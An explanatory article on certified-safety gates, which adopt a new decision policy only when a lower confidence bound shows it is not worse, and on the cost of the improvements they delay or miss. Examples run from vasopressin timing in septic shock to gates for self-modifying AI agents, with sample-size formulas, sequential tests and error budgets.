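# The cost of waiting for proof: how certified-safety gates delay better policies

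## What a certified-safety gate is and what it can cost

A certified-safety gate is a rule for when a hospital, a company or a piece of software may replace its current way of making decisions. The current policy stays in place until data show, at a confidence level chosen beforehand, that the proposed one is better, or at least not worse by more than a stated amount. Drug regulators, online companies and machine-learning researchers all use versions of this rule. It is meant to stop harmful changes, but it also delays, and sometimes permanently blocks, changes that would have helped.

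In septic shock, for example, an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors raise it with norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin, if the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing, but they disagree about when to add it. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) describes a hospital whose written rule is to start vasopressin only once norepinephrine reaches 0.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

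Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, derived a possible challenger. They applied reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that searches for the decisions leading to the highest total reward, to the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The resulting rule is applied each hour to the patient's current condition. In three external datasets, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, compared with the 31% who received it from clinicians. Vasopressin would also have been started at a lower median norepinephrine dose, 0.20 rather than 0.37.

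Should the hospital switch? Nobody can rerun last year's patients under the new rule, so the researchers estimated how it would have done from records of what clinicians actually did, a technique known as off-policy evaluation. They scored patients on a mixture of survival, blood pressure, organ function and other signs. On that score the learned rule came out 31 points ahead of clinicians' practice, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. A certified-safety gate ignores the 31 and looks at the 15. That number is the lower confidence bound on the difference, and since it lies above zero, the gate adopts the new rule. Had the interval run from −5 to 67, the best estimate would still have been 31 and the gate would have kept the old rule. (The 31 points measure an advantage over average practice elsewhere; a hospital with its own written threshold would have to work out the difference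 against that threshold.)

### The terms, and what the gate guarantees

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A dosing rule is a policy, as are a shop's pricing rule and the setup of an AI agent, meaning the prompts, tools and instructions with which a language model carries out tasks. A policy's value is the average result it would achieve over the cases it will be used on. This value can only be estimated from results on a sample of cases, which makes policies hard to compare. The policy now in use is the incumbent, or baseline, and the proposed replacement is the candidate.

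Two probabilities describe a gate. The error level, written α, is the largest probability of a wrong adoption that the gate permits in one test. The power is the probability that the gate adopts a candidate that is truly better. Designers choose α but mostly have to find out what the power is.

The gate adopts a candidate only if L is above zero, where L is the lower confidence bound on Δ, the candidate's value minus the incumbent's. The bound is constructed so that L exceeds the true Δ with probability at most α. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, Δ is zero or negative, so any L above zero also exceeds Δ. The gate therefore adopts such a candidate with probability at most α. A small or noisy dataset lowers L, but the guarantee still holds as long as the bound is valid for the data at hand.

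The gate offers no similar guarantee that it will adopt a good candidate. Even when Δ is positive, the gate adopts the candidate only if L exceeds zero. The probability that this happens, called the gate's power, depends on the size of the advantage, the number of cases, the noise in them and the method of computing L. Power can fall to zero without breaking the guarantee. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) designed a gate for self-modifying software in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. They point out that a gate that rejects every proposal trivially avoids wrong adoptions, and conclude that anyone judging a gate must also consider its power and the cost of its tests.

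| | The gate adopts the candidate | The gate keeps it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate truly better** | Gain (probability: the power) | Missed improvement (probability: 1 − power) |
| **Candidate no better** | Wrong adoption (probability: at most α) | Correct rejection (probability: at least 1 − α) |

Statisticians call a wrong adoption a type 1 error and a missed improvement a type 2 error.

Many gates let a candidate fall short of the incumbent by up to a set amount, ε, which medical statisticians call a non-inferiority margin. The gate then adopts a candidate when L is above −ε. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide candidates into three groups. Those worse than the incumbent by ε or more are unacceptable, those better than it are improvements, and those in between are tolerable but not improvements. With this margin, the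 gate's guarantee covers only the adoption of unacceptable candidates. The margin also makes real improvements easier to adopt, which matters because, as Gao and colleagues note, overly conservative gates may reject beneficial updates.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that illustrates these terms. The trial was designed to compare starting vasopressin early, at a norepinephrine dose of 0.1, with starting it late, at 0.4. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched between the two every month. The planners set the error level at 0.05 and estimated that 2,050 patients over 16 months would give 80% power to detect a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%. So if starting early saved 5.4 lives per hundred patients, the trial would have a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. It would miss a saving of two lives per hundred,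 which most hospitals would welcome, about four times in five.

### "Not proven better" and "worse"

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) built a safety gate into a learning algorithm. The user sets a minimum value for the policy and an error level, and the algorithm returns either a new policy or the message "No Solution Found". They wrote that calling a policy safe is "a statement about our belief" given the data, not about the policy itself. The same must hold for a rejection, which means only that this method has not yet found enough evidence that the policy is safe.

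A lower bound on a policy's value can fall far below the true value. *Lecture 12* (Brunskill, 2018), a set of teaching slides, describes a policy whose true value was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. From 100,000 trial runs, a textbook method produced a 95% lower bound millions below zero, although no policy can score below zero on that scale. The method was useless for those data, and a gate that relied on it would have rejected almost any policy.

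Real hospital data can produce the same split. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care and evaluated it in two ways on the same 2,531 admissions. The candidate clearly passed under the first method, which fits a model of long-run results. Its estimated value was 0.390, with a lower bound of 0.361, against −0.051 for the clinicians. The second method gives more weight to past patients whose treatment was closer to what the candidate would have chosen. Its interval for the candidate ran from −3.197 to 1.222, against 0.283 for the clinicians, which is a clear fail. Hardly any patients had received matching treatment, so the 2,531 admissions carried about as much information as 3.33 would have. The resulting interval is so wide that it includes values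 much worse and much better than the clinicians'.

Passing the gate is not proof either if the bound rests on old records, because a confidence bound allows for chance but not for what doctors noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. *ABC's of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, urged caution about the learned vasopressin rule because its apparent effect on deaths was larger than earlier randomised trials would suggest. The trial in Utah and Idaho has since finished, with 3,959 patients, and Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) and Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) both report no benefit from starting early. So a hospital that had waited for a randomised trial before starting vasopressin earlier would apparently have lost little. But the trial compared two fixed thresholds and did not test the learned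 rule, which sets the timing for each patient, so that rule remains unproven and may be wrong.

The policy already in use does not have to pass the gate. International guidelines suggest adding vasopressin at norepinephrine doses of 0.25 to 0.5, and *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (2026) notes that this range came from expert practice, not randomised evidence. The gate now makes the range harder to replace, though the range might well have failed the gate if it had been proposed as a new policy.

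### Three forms of under-deployment

Under-deployment is the benefit lost because better candidates come into use late or never. The simplest form is late adoption, where the gate eventually passes the candidate. The loss is then the gain per case multiplied by the number of cases the incumbent handled in the meantime. The vasopressin trial began enrolling patients in February 2024, and news of the result came in October 2026. If an early start had saved the 5.4 lives per hundred that the planners hoped to detect, 54 of every thousand patients who got the late start during those 32 months would have died avoidably.

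Waiting longer does not help when a rejection is permanent. Sometimes an organisation tests a candidate once and drops it. Sometimes the incumbent itself prevents the evidence from building up. If clinicians almost never dose the way the candidate would, another year of their records adds almost nothing. At the ratio Lee and colleagues found, it would take about 76,000 real admissions to get the equivalent of 100 informative ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that if past decisions never cover what the candidate would do, no amount of such data can reliably support an improvement without further assumptions. Getting the missing evidence requires trying the candidate, which the gate forbids.

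A gate can also keep candidates from being proposed at all, because they are not expected to pass. Before the real test, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues searches for the policy with the best predicted value among those it predicts will pass. When data are scarce, one version also restricts the search to blends of the incumbent and a new policy. With an even blend, an action that the incumbent takes 40% of the time must be taken between 20% and 70% of the time. These restrictions avoid wasting scarce data on tests with little chance of success, and they guard against flukes. But a bold policy that is hard to verify may never reach the gate, even if it is better than anything near the incumbent. The gate's log will then record the successful adoption of a modest candidate and omit the bolder policy.

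### Why missed improvements leave so little trace

When a bad candidate policy is adopted, patients suffer or sales drop, and people can compare results from before and after the change. A good candidate that the gate holds back produces no results, so there is nothing to compare the incumbent's results with, and they look normal. Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived under the better policy.

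Those who do suspect a loss may have reasons to keep quiet. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the wrongful delay or rejection of a medicine "usually a media non-event". It adds that manufacturers hesitate to antagonise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, or to alarm their investors with a public quarrel. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that a regulator with very few wrong approvals may have kept out many good drugs to achieve that. Both pieces favour looser drug approval, but they seem right that such losses are hard to see. That doesn't tell us how large the losses are, and they could be small.

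Sometimes another country provides the missing comparison. *FDA Drug Approval*, an old report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the average approval time at 20 months and found that foreign countries had approved some important drugs sooner. Such comparisons can show that a drug was adopted late, but they aren't available for drugs that no country approved or that no company thought worth submitting.

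### Where gates operate, and how anyone could measure the loss

In batch reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of past data, the gate is often part of the algorithm, as it was for Thomas and colleagues. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, applied the same kind of test to a learned rule for giving steroids in sepsis. The rule passed because the 95% lower bound on its expected reward exceeded the clinicians' average. Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues place gates inside AI agents that rewrite their own setup. Some gates require a candidate to meet a fixed standard rather than beat the incumbent. *READY or Not* (2026) qualifies an AI agent for clinical cases only if the 95% lower bound on its success reaches a set level. Wu and colleagues credit earlier work on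 medical software by Feng and colleagues, who in 2021 studied rules for approving each new version against those already approved. Online companies test a new feature on a random share of users before releasing it to everyone, and medicines regulators ask for trials before a drug goes on sale.

The loss from such a gate can be calculated exactly for a given true advantage, noise level and error level, but the calculation doesn't show how large the advantages are in practice or how often better candidates turn up. In a controlled experiment, the experimenter can count the missed improvements by looking up every candidate's true value in a simulator or in a table of results computed beforehand, like the one Wu and colleagues used. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), for instance, reports how often its gate returned a policy worse than the baseline and, separately, how often it returned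 a better one. Such counts depend on which candidates the experimenter includes, and any gate will appear to lose little if the experiment is full of large improvements that are easy to detect. Records of working gates involve real candidates and real stakes, and because they include dates, they are most useful for studying late adoption. For a candidate that never ran anywhere, the records contain at most a rejection letter, so any figure for the lives or money lost has to come from a model of what would have happened.

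## Theory: how long one change must wait

The delay is easiest to calculate for a single candidate that really is better than the incumbent, at a gate that tests it once. Suppose both policies can handle the same cases, such as two versions of an AI agent attempting the same tasks, and each result is scored from 0 to 1. Subtracting the incumbent's score from the candidate's gives a difference between −1 and 1 for each case. The true average of these differences, μ, is the Δ of the previous section for a candidate whose advantage is real. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then μ = 0.05 means five more correct answers in every hundred.

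### From an error level to a number of cases

A test on n cases yields an observed average, X̄, which may be above or below the true mean μ by chance. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large gap between them. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) states it for values in any fixed range. If the n values are independent and lie between −1 and 1, then for any δ between 0 and 1, X̄ exceeds μ by √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) or more with probability at most δ. The same bound applies to X̄ falling below μ by that amount.

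Setting δ equal to the error level α produces the lower confidence bound:

L = X̄ − √(2 ln(1/α)/n)

A better candidate can still fail to push L above zero, because X̄ may come out low. Let β be the chance of such a miss that the planners will accept, so that the power is at least 1 − β. By the same inequality, X̄ falls more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n) below μ with probability at most β. So the candidate passes with probability at least 1 − β whenever μ is larger than the two square roots added together. Solving for n gives a sufficient number of cases:

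n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Wu and colleagues use this formula for their gate on self-modifying software. With a gain of 0.05 and β = 0.2, the gate requires about 7,200 cases at α = 0.05, 9,330 at α = 0.01 and 12,150 at α = 0.001. Cutting the permitted risk fiftyfold, from the loosest of these levels to the strictest, therefore makes the wait only 1.7 times as long. At α = 0.05, halving the gain to 0.025 quadruples the wait to 28,800 cases, and reducing it just to 0.0385 lengthens the wait about as much as the fiftyfold cut in risk does. The wait depends on the logarithm of the error level but on the inverse square of the gain, so the choice between 95% and 99% confidence matters less than the size of the gain.

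Steier finds the same pattern beyond Hoeffding's inequality, in nearly every guarantee of this type that researchers proved for reinforcement learning between 2018 and 2025. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of one over the error level and with the inverse square of the desired accuracy. It is also multiplied by factors that depend on how well the data cover the new policy, how complex the problem is and how many decisions follow one another.

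### The benefit lost in the meantime

While the test runs, the incumbent policy handles the cases. If each case it serves yields one observation, the organisation forgoes a gain of μ on each of n cases, or μn in total. Since n is proportional to 1/μ², the total loss is proportional to 1/μ. The organisation loses more in total when the gain per case is smaller, because the longer wait more than offsets the smaller loss per case.

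This pattern holds only until n reaches the horizon H, the number of cases the organisation will handle before the choice stops mattering, perhaps because it retires the product. Once n exceeds H, the gate doesn't adopt the candidate in time, and the loss is μH, the candidate's entire benefit. A smaller gain then means a smaller loss. The table uses α = 0.05, β = 0.2 and a horizon of 100,000 cases. One unit of benefit is one point of score, such as one more correct answer, or one more survivor if the score records survival.

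| True gain μ | Sufficient cases n | Benefit lost to the wait | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 450 | 90 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1,800 | 180 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 7,200 | 360 | 7% |
| 0.025 | 28,800 | 720 | 29% |
| 0.0134 | 100,000 | 1,340 | all |
| 0.005 | 720,000 | 500 | all |

At these settings n is about 18/μ², so the loss peaks where 18/μ equals μH. That happens at a gain of √(18/H), where the loss is √(18H), or about 1,340 units for this horizon. Tightening the error level to 0.001 raises the peak only to about 1,740. Ten times as many cases would roughly triple the worst loss, so the worst loss per case is smaller for an organisation with more traffic.

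These sums do not include misses. If the organisation drops a candidate for good after one failed test, a miss at a gain of 0.05 loses the full 5,000 units. A one-in-five chance of a miss then adds more than 900 units to the expected loss, compared with the 360 lost by waiting. Planning for a 1% chance of a miss would lengthen the test to about 12,000 cases and cut the total expected loss from nearly 1,300 units to about 650. With a long horizon and a single attempt, a longer test can therefore reduce under-deployment.

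The calculations also assume that nobody benefits from the candidate during the test. In a randomised test, half of the cases get each policy. Hoeffding's inequality requires the same total number of cases, but half of them already get the better policy, so the loss from waiting is half as large. But if the candidate turns out to be worse, half of the cases will have received it.

These figures are all on the high side, because the formula gives a sufficient number of cases, not the minimum. Where the formula gives 7,200, a standard test based on the normal distribution would need about 2,470, even if the scores were as noisy as their range allows. That test is approximate but usually accurate at such sizes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) tested two exact methods in a million trials on data with a long upper tail. Their 95% lower bounds never exceeded the true mean, though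 5% of them were allowed to. A gate that relies on such a bound is set to allow a 5% risk but imposes a wait suited to a much smaller one.

But better statistics can't eliminate the wait. Wu and colleagues calculated the highest power any valid test could have to detect a gain of 0.10 from at most 512 differences, each either +1 or −1. They set the error level at about 0.00045, the kind of small share each test gets when one error budget has to cover many tests. Their own test had 4.6% power, well below the maximum of 14.6%, but even the best possible test would have missed the improvement about six times in seven.

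### Tolerated losses and quieter data

A tolerated loss ε shortens the wait. The gate then adopts a change when L is above −ε, so μ + ε replaces μ in the formula. For a gain of 0.05, a tolerated loss of 0.05 cuts the requirement from 7,200 cases to 1,800. The same tolerated loss shortens the wait far more for small gains. For a gain of 0.01, the requirement drops from 180,000 cases, which is beyond the horizon in the table, to 5,000. But the gate now also lets through slight losses, which may add up over many changes.

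Taking the variance of the data into account can also reduce the number of cases needed, without reducing safety. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) explains that Hoeffding's interval in effect assumes the largest variance the range permits. Real comparisons often vary much less. If two versions of a program score the same on 90% of cases, most of the differences are zero and their standard deviation is at most about 0.32, compared with 1 in the worst case. For such data, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, reduces the requirement from 7,200 cases to about 950, but the variance must be known beforehand. The "empirical" version estimates the variance from the same data, which widens the interval and raises the requirement to roughly 1,500.

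Newer intervals avoid most of that penalty by treating a test as a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, on each case, bets part of it on the candidate being better. If the candidate is no better, the game is at best fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Great wealth is therefore evidence that the candidate is better. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, turned this idea into confidence intervals, most of which adapt to the true variance. Shekhar and Ramdas proved that with large samples the betting interval is no wider than Bernstein's, even though it doesn't require knowing the variance. They also proved that, apart from a logarithmic term, it is at most about twice as wide as the narrowest interval any valid method could produce.

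Treating tests as bets improves even Hoeffding's own test, which corresponds to a gambler who makes the same bet every time and may reach a wealth of 1/α, keep betting and fall back below it. *STaR-Bets* (2025) recalculates each bet from the wealth still needed and the number of cases left, and proves that this test is never worse than the original. An organisation that still gates on the textbook formula accepts delay without gaining any extra protection.

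### Checking while the data arrive

Everything so far requires planners to choose n in advance, which means guessing μ. If they plan for a gain of 0.05 and the true gain is 0.2, the fixed test still runs for 7,200 cases and loses 1,440 units, when 450 cases would have been enough, with a loss of 90 units. Planners could instead watch the results and adopt the candidate as soon as L rises above zero, but with an ordinary bound this destroys the guarantee, since every look is another chance for a fluke to pass. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) note in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that online companies often monitor tests this way even though statisticians have long known that it inflates the error rate.

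Their solution is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − α. A gate may then look after every case and stop whenever it likes. One version has a simple formula. For differences between −1 and 1, the lower bound after t cases is

L = X̄ − 1.7 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(5.2/α))/t)

The double logarithm accounts for unlimited checking and grows extremely slowly, from about 2.0 at 1,000 cases to 2.7 at a million. At α = 0.05 and a gain of 0.05, this bound needs about 13,650 cases for an 80% chance of passing, nearly twice the 7,200 of the fixed test. At a gain of 0.2 it needs about 820, and nobody has to know the gain beforehand. Continuous checking therefore takes longer than a fixed test when planners predicted the gain correctly, but much less time when the candidate is better than they expected.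 Howard and colleagues recommend tighter versions for practical use. One of them stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size, though doubling the width can mean up to four times as many cases.

The gambler's wealth serves the same purpose. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines it as a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds, which here means that the candidate is no better. By Markov's inequality, such a number then reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The gambler's running wealth keeps this property at every moment, so a gate with α = 0.05 can adopt the candidate whenever the wealth reaches 20. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that sequential e-values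 are formally equivalent to the methods medical statisticians have used for years in adaptive clinical trials, where investigators can change the sample size midway.

How fast the wealth grows depends on the fraction of it bet on each case. When each difference is either +1 or −1, the best fraction equals the gain. With a gain of 0.05, the wealth typically takes about 2,400 cases to reach 20. A gambler who bets too much may never reach 20, because each loss removes more than the next win restores. Wu and colleagues fixed the fraction at 0.2 in one simulation and point out that the wealth did not tend to grow at gains of 0.05 and 0.10. More data would not have helped those candidates much, though the guarantee against wrong adoptions still held.

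Researchers disagree about how much of the loss from continuous checking is unavoidable. In an example from Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, an ordinary test on 100 observations has 91% power. The best-known sequential test has 79% power even when the true effect is given, and 47% when the effect must be estimated along the way. Koning and van Meer show that this gap can be avoided. After each observation, their method calculates the probability that the ordinary test will reject at the end, assuming the candidate is no better. This running probability is a valid measure of evidence at any time, and after the last observation it matches the ordinary test exactly. In their illustration, however, the probability passes 0.999 after 77 observations but doesn't reach 1 until the hundredth, so adopting early requires a lower threshold, and something must be given up in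 exchange.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a gate that stops once the predicted chance of a final rejection crosses a preset threshold. To match the power of an ordinary fixed-sample test, the gate needs a maximum sample about 2% larger, but when the candidate is truly better it saves 20% to 25% of the observations on average. In one simulation it had 91% power, compared with 90% for the ordinary test and 44% for a test based on e-values. Holmes and Walker also replayed the International Stroke Trial, which compared deaths among 19,397 patients with and without aspirin. The gate would have stopped after 7 months of a 15-month record with the same conclusion. A confidence sequence is better suited to an organisation that can't say how long it will be willing to wait, because unlike this gate it doesn't need a planned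 maximum.

### When the evidence comes from the incumbent's records

If a gate allows no trial of the candidate, the evidence has to come from off-policy evaluation, which usually relies on importance weights. The weight of a recorded decision is the candidate's probability of making it divided by the incumbent's. Multiplying each result by its weight and averaging gives an estimate of the candidate's value that is right on average, as long as the incumbent has some chance of making any decision the candidate might make.

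The estimate is right on average but noisy. Suppose the candidate always gives a drug that the incumbent gives to 5% of patients. Those patients get a weight of 20 and all the others a weight of zero, so 1,000 records contain only 50 useful ones. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that Hoeffding-type bounds depend on the largest weight and Bernstein-type bounds on the average squared weight. Both equal 20 here. Because the wait under a Hoeffding gate grows with the square of the largest weight, that gate needs about 400 times as many cases as it would if the candidate had been in use. A Bernstein gate needs about 20 times as many.

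Longer sequences of decisions make the problem much worse, because the weights multiply. If the incumbent chooses by coin flip at each of 20 steps, and so matches the candidate half the time at each step, only about one record in a million matches at every step, and it gets a weight of about a million. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports an experiment with a simulated car that must climb a hill in 20 steps. This is the experiment in Brunskill's slides where Hoeffding's bound came out millions below zero. The largest possible weighted result was about 2.5 billion, though the largest among 100,000 recorded runs was about 316. The empirical Bernstein bound was also useless, at −129,703.

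Thomas and colleagues made the test usable by capping every weighted result at a threshold, here about 100. The cap shrinks the range from billions to 100, and because it can only lower the average, a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They chose the cap with a twentieth of the data and computed the bound with the rest, which gave 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191. A gate could therefore reject or admit a good policy on the same 100,000 runs, depending on which valid bound its designers had chosen.

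Thomas later applied the capped bound to a simulator that Adobe had built from a large company's website. The incumbent's advertisements had a click rate of 0.00432, and the candidate's true rate was 0.004957, about 15% higher. With 100,000 visitor records, the lower bound was 0.00447, so even this large improvement passed only narrowly.

No choice of bound solves the problem in general. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews proofs that, without further assumptions, the data any method needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If the problem has a limited number of distinct situations, and the records cover those the candidate would reach, the requirement grows only as the square or cube of the number of decisions. Methods that achieve this rate estimate how often each situation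 occurs instead of multiplying weights along the whole sequence. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that two popular refinements of importance weighting don't always reduce the noise when sequences have finite length.

The same difficulty arises in a single step with language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring program picks the one to show. Raising N can improve the answers, but it also favours answers that the model rarely gives when it writes only one. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, evaluated such policies from records with one graded answer per prompt. In a simulation, the 95% interval around their estimate was almost nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N =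 8, and narrowing it to match would take more than 70 times as many records. Their gate keeps N = 1 unless the lower bound on the improvement from some larger N is above zero. It chose harmful settings less often than a rule that took the best estimate, but it is also liable to choose a smaller N than more data would justify.

The wait is infinite in the case Steier warns of, where the incumbent never makes a decision that the candidate would make. The weight is then undefined, and *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* shows that the error bound contains a bias term that more data can't shrink. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) explains why fixed rules are especially prone to this problem. Data on similar choices doesn't help evaluate a candidate that always picks one action per case, and an incumbent that follows a fixed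 rule leaves whole groups of actions untried. Adding a little randomness to the incumbent's decisions prevents the problem, if the organisation permits it.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) compared the two routes to adoption directly in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*. The task was to recognise handwritten digits. The incumbent was a simple classifier, and the candidate was a more flexible one that was about 17 percentage points more accurate. They made the incumbent choose every digit at least 1% of the time, which kept all weights at or below 100. One gate used only the incumbent's records to compute a confidence sequence for the difference in accuracy, and the other ran an ordinary randomised test. At an error level of 0.01, the off-policy gate passed the candidate after 657 cases and the randomised test passed it after 440, with 220 for each policy.

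The two tests differ more in lost benefit than in time. The incumbent served all 657 cases during the off-policy test, which lost about 112 correct answers, and 220 cases during the randomised test, which lost about 37. If the candidate had been 17 points worse than the incumbent, the randomised test would have lost about 37 correct answers and the off-policy test none. If gains and losses of this size matter equally, the off-policy test does better on average only when fewer than about one in three candidates is an improvement. The comparison favours off-policy evaluation because the gain is very large, each case involves one decision and the incumbent's probabilities are known exactly, and hospital records meet none of these conditions.

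### Proving that failures are rare

Some gates require a candidate's failure rate to be below a fixed limit p. Suppose the candidate completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p or more, the probability of this would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn). For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, which takes about ln(20)/p, or roughly 3/p, trials. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and below one in a million about 3 million. Equivalently, after n clean trials the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Wu and colleagues saw no wrong adoptions in 2,000 simulated runs of their gate on one task, so the true rate could still be 0.15%. The slightly more cautious interval they report extends to 0.19%.

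The wait here grows with 1/p rather than 1/p², but good candidates often fail the test. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure. To pass four times in five, it has to be about thirteen times safer than the limit. Planners can allow for one failure if they decide to do so beforehand, but the test then needs about 4.7/p trials. When failures are as rare as fatal crashes, the same arithmetic produces the enormous test mileages that analysts have calculated for automated vehicles.

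## Theory: what happens over many changes

Few organisations stop after one candidate. An online shop tests new pricing rules all year, and an AI agent that rewrites its own prompts can keep proposing changes for as long as it runs. Suppose 40 candidates in a row are no better than the incumbent, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and on average two pass, even though every test meets its error level. A wrongly adopted policy then becomes the incumbent that later candidates have to beat.

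An error budget limits the risk for the whole series of changes. How many improvements the gate misses later depends heavily on which kind of risk the budget limits.

### Three quantities a budget can limit

The strictest budget limits the probability of ever making a wrong adoption. Wu and colleagues use it for self-modifying software. The gate gives each test its own error level, and the levels must add up to no more than the budget. The probability of at least one wrong adoption never exceeds the sum of the probabilities of each, so the limit holds even when earlier results influence later candidates. The gate must fix the candidate and the level before using the test data, and each test must be valid whatever happened before it. Each test uses up its level whether or not the candidate passes, and resetting the count after a restart voids the guarantee.

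A budget can instead limit the expected number of wrong adoptions. The sum of the separate error probabilities bounds this number, so the gate just described limits both the expected number of wrong adoptions and the probability of making any. The two kinds of budget differ when an organisation can tolerate several errors. An average of at most three harmful updates a year is a sensible budget for a shop that can undo a bad pricing rule within days, but it cannot be expressed as a probability.

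Gao and colleagues limit the expected share of adoptions that are wrong, which they call the false evolution rate. If a gate makes R adoptions and F of them are wrong, the rate is the average of F/R over all the ways the series could turn out, with F/R counted as zero when there are no adoptions. A gate that adopts 100 candidates, five of them wrong, breaks the strictest rule, but only 5% of its adoptions are wrong.

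Under this rule, a new mistake counts for less as adoptions accumulate. After nine adoptions, a bad tenth one makes up only a tenth of the total. The gate therefore divides the level of each test by one plus the number of adoptions so far, and subtracts the result from its budget. Gao and colleagues set a budget of 0.30 for 30 rounds, so an even split uses 0.01 per round. The level is then 0.01 before the first adoption, 0.02 after it and 0.10 after nine. In their version, a language model also reads the history and allots more of the budget to candidates that look promising. If it judges them badly, the gate misses more improvements, but the guarantee still holds.

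This helps only a series that is already going well. If every candidate is unacceptable, any adoption makes the share of wrong adoptions 100%, so the false evolution rate equals the probability of any wrong adoption. The time saved is also modest. By the Hoeffding formula in the previous section, certifying a gain of 0.05 with the tolerated loss of 0.10 that Gao and colleagues chose takes about 1,040 cases at a level of 0.01 and 690 at a level of 0.10. Without the tolerated loss, it would take 9,330 cases at the 0.01 level, so most of the saving comes from the tolerated loss. Feng and colleagues studied how such losses can add up in medical software.

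### How the level shrinks and adoptions end

When the number of tests is unknown, the levels must form an infinite series with a finite sum. One schedule gives the k-th test a fraction 1/[k(k+1)] of the budget. This fraction equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so the first n fractions add up to 1 − 1/(n+1), which is always less than 1. The table shows the effect for a budget of 0.05. The third column uses the Hoeffding formula with 80% power. The last column gives more of the limits on power that Wu and colleagues calculated for differences of +1 or −1.

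| Test | Error level | Sufficient cases for a gain of 0.05 | Highest possible power for a gain of 0.10 with 512 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test, no series | 0.05 | 7,200 | 73% |
| 1st in the series | 0.025 | 8,140 | 62% |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 9,560 | 45% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 13,080 | 15% |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 16,150 | 4% |

The shrinking level is a moderate burden for an organisation that can collect more data. Even the thousandth test needs only about 23,000 cases, 3.2 times as many as a single test. But if every test is limited to 512 cases, power collapses within a few dozen tests.

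The schedule favours early candidates. With exactly 40 tests planned, an even split would give each a level of 0.00125, more than the schedule gives any test from the sixth on. An organisation that uses the schedule should therefore test its most promising candidates first. It can also screen out weak ones beforehand on separate data, because only the confirming test draws on the budget.

Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence per test stays limited forever, adoptions eventually stop with probability 1. Limited evidence means that there is a number C such that no set of test results is ever more than C times as likely with the real candidate as with a candidate that offers no improvement. The k-th test, run at level αₖ, passes a candidate without improvement with probability at most αₖ, so it passes the real one with probability at most C × αₖ. Adding these bounds over all tests shows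 that the expected number of adoptions is at most C times the budget, however many candidates arrive and however good they are.

If no candidate gains more than 0.10, each difference is +1 or −1, and no test uses more than 50 cases, then C is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. With a budget of 0.05, the gate will make fewer than six adoptions on average over an unlimited series. With 512 cases and gains of any size, C rises to 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits, and the theorem is no longer useful for predicting when adoptions will stop. The last column of the table is more useful in that case. By the fortieth test, even the best possible test misses a gain of 0.10 about 24 times in 25.

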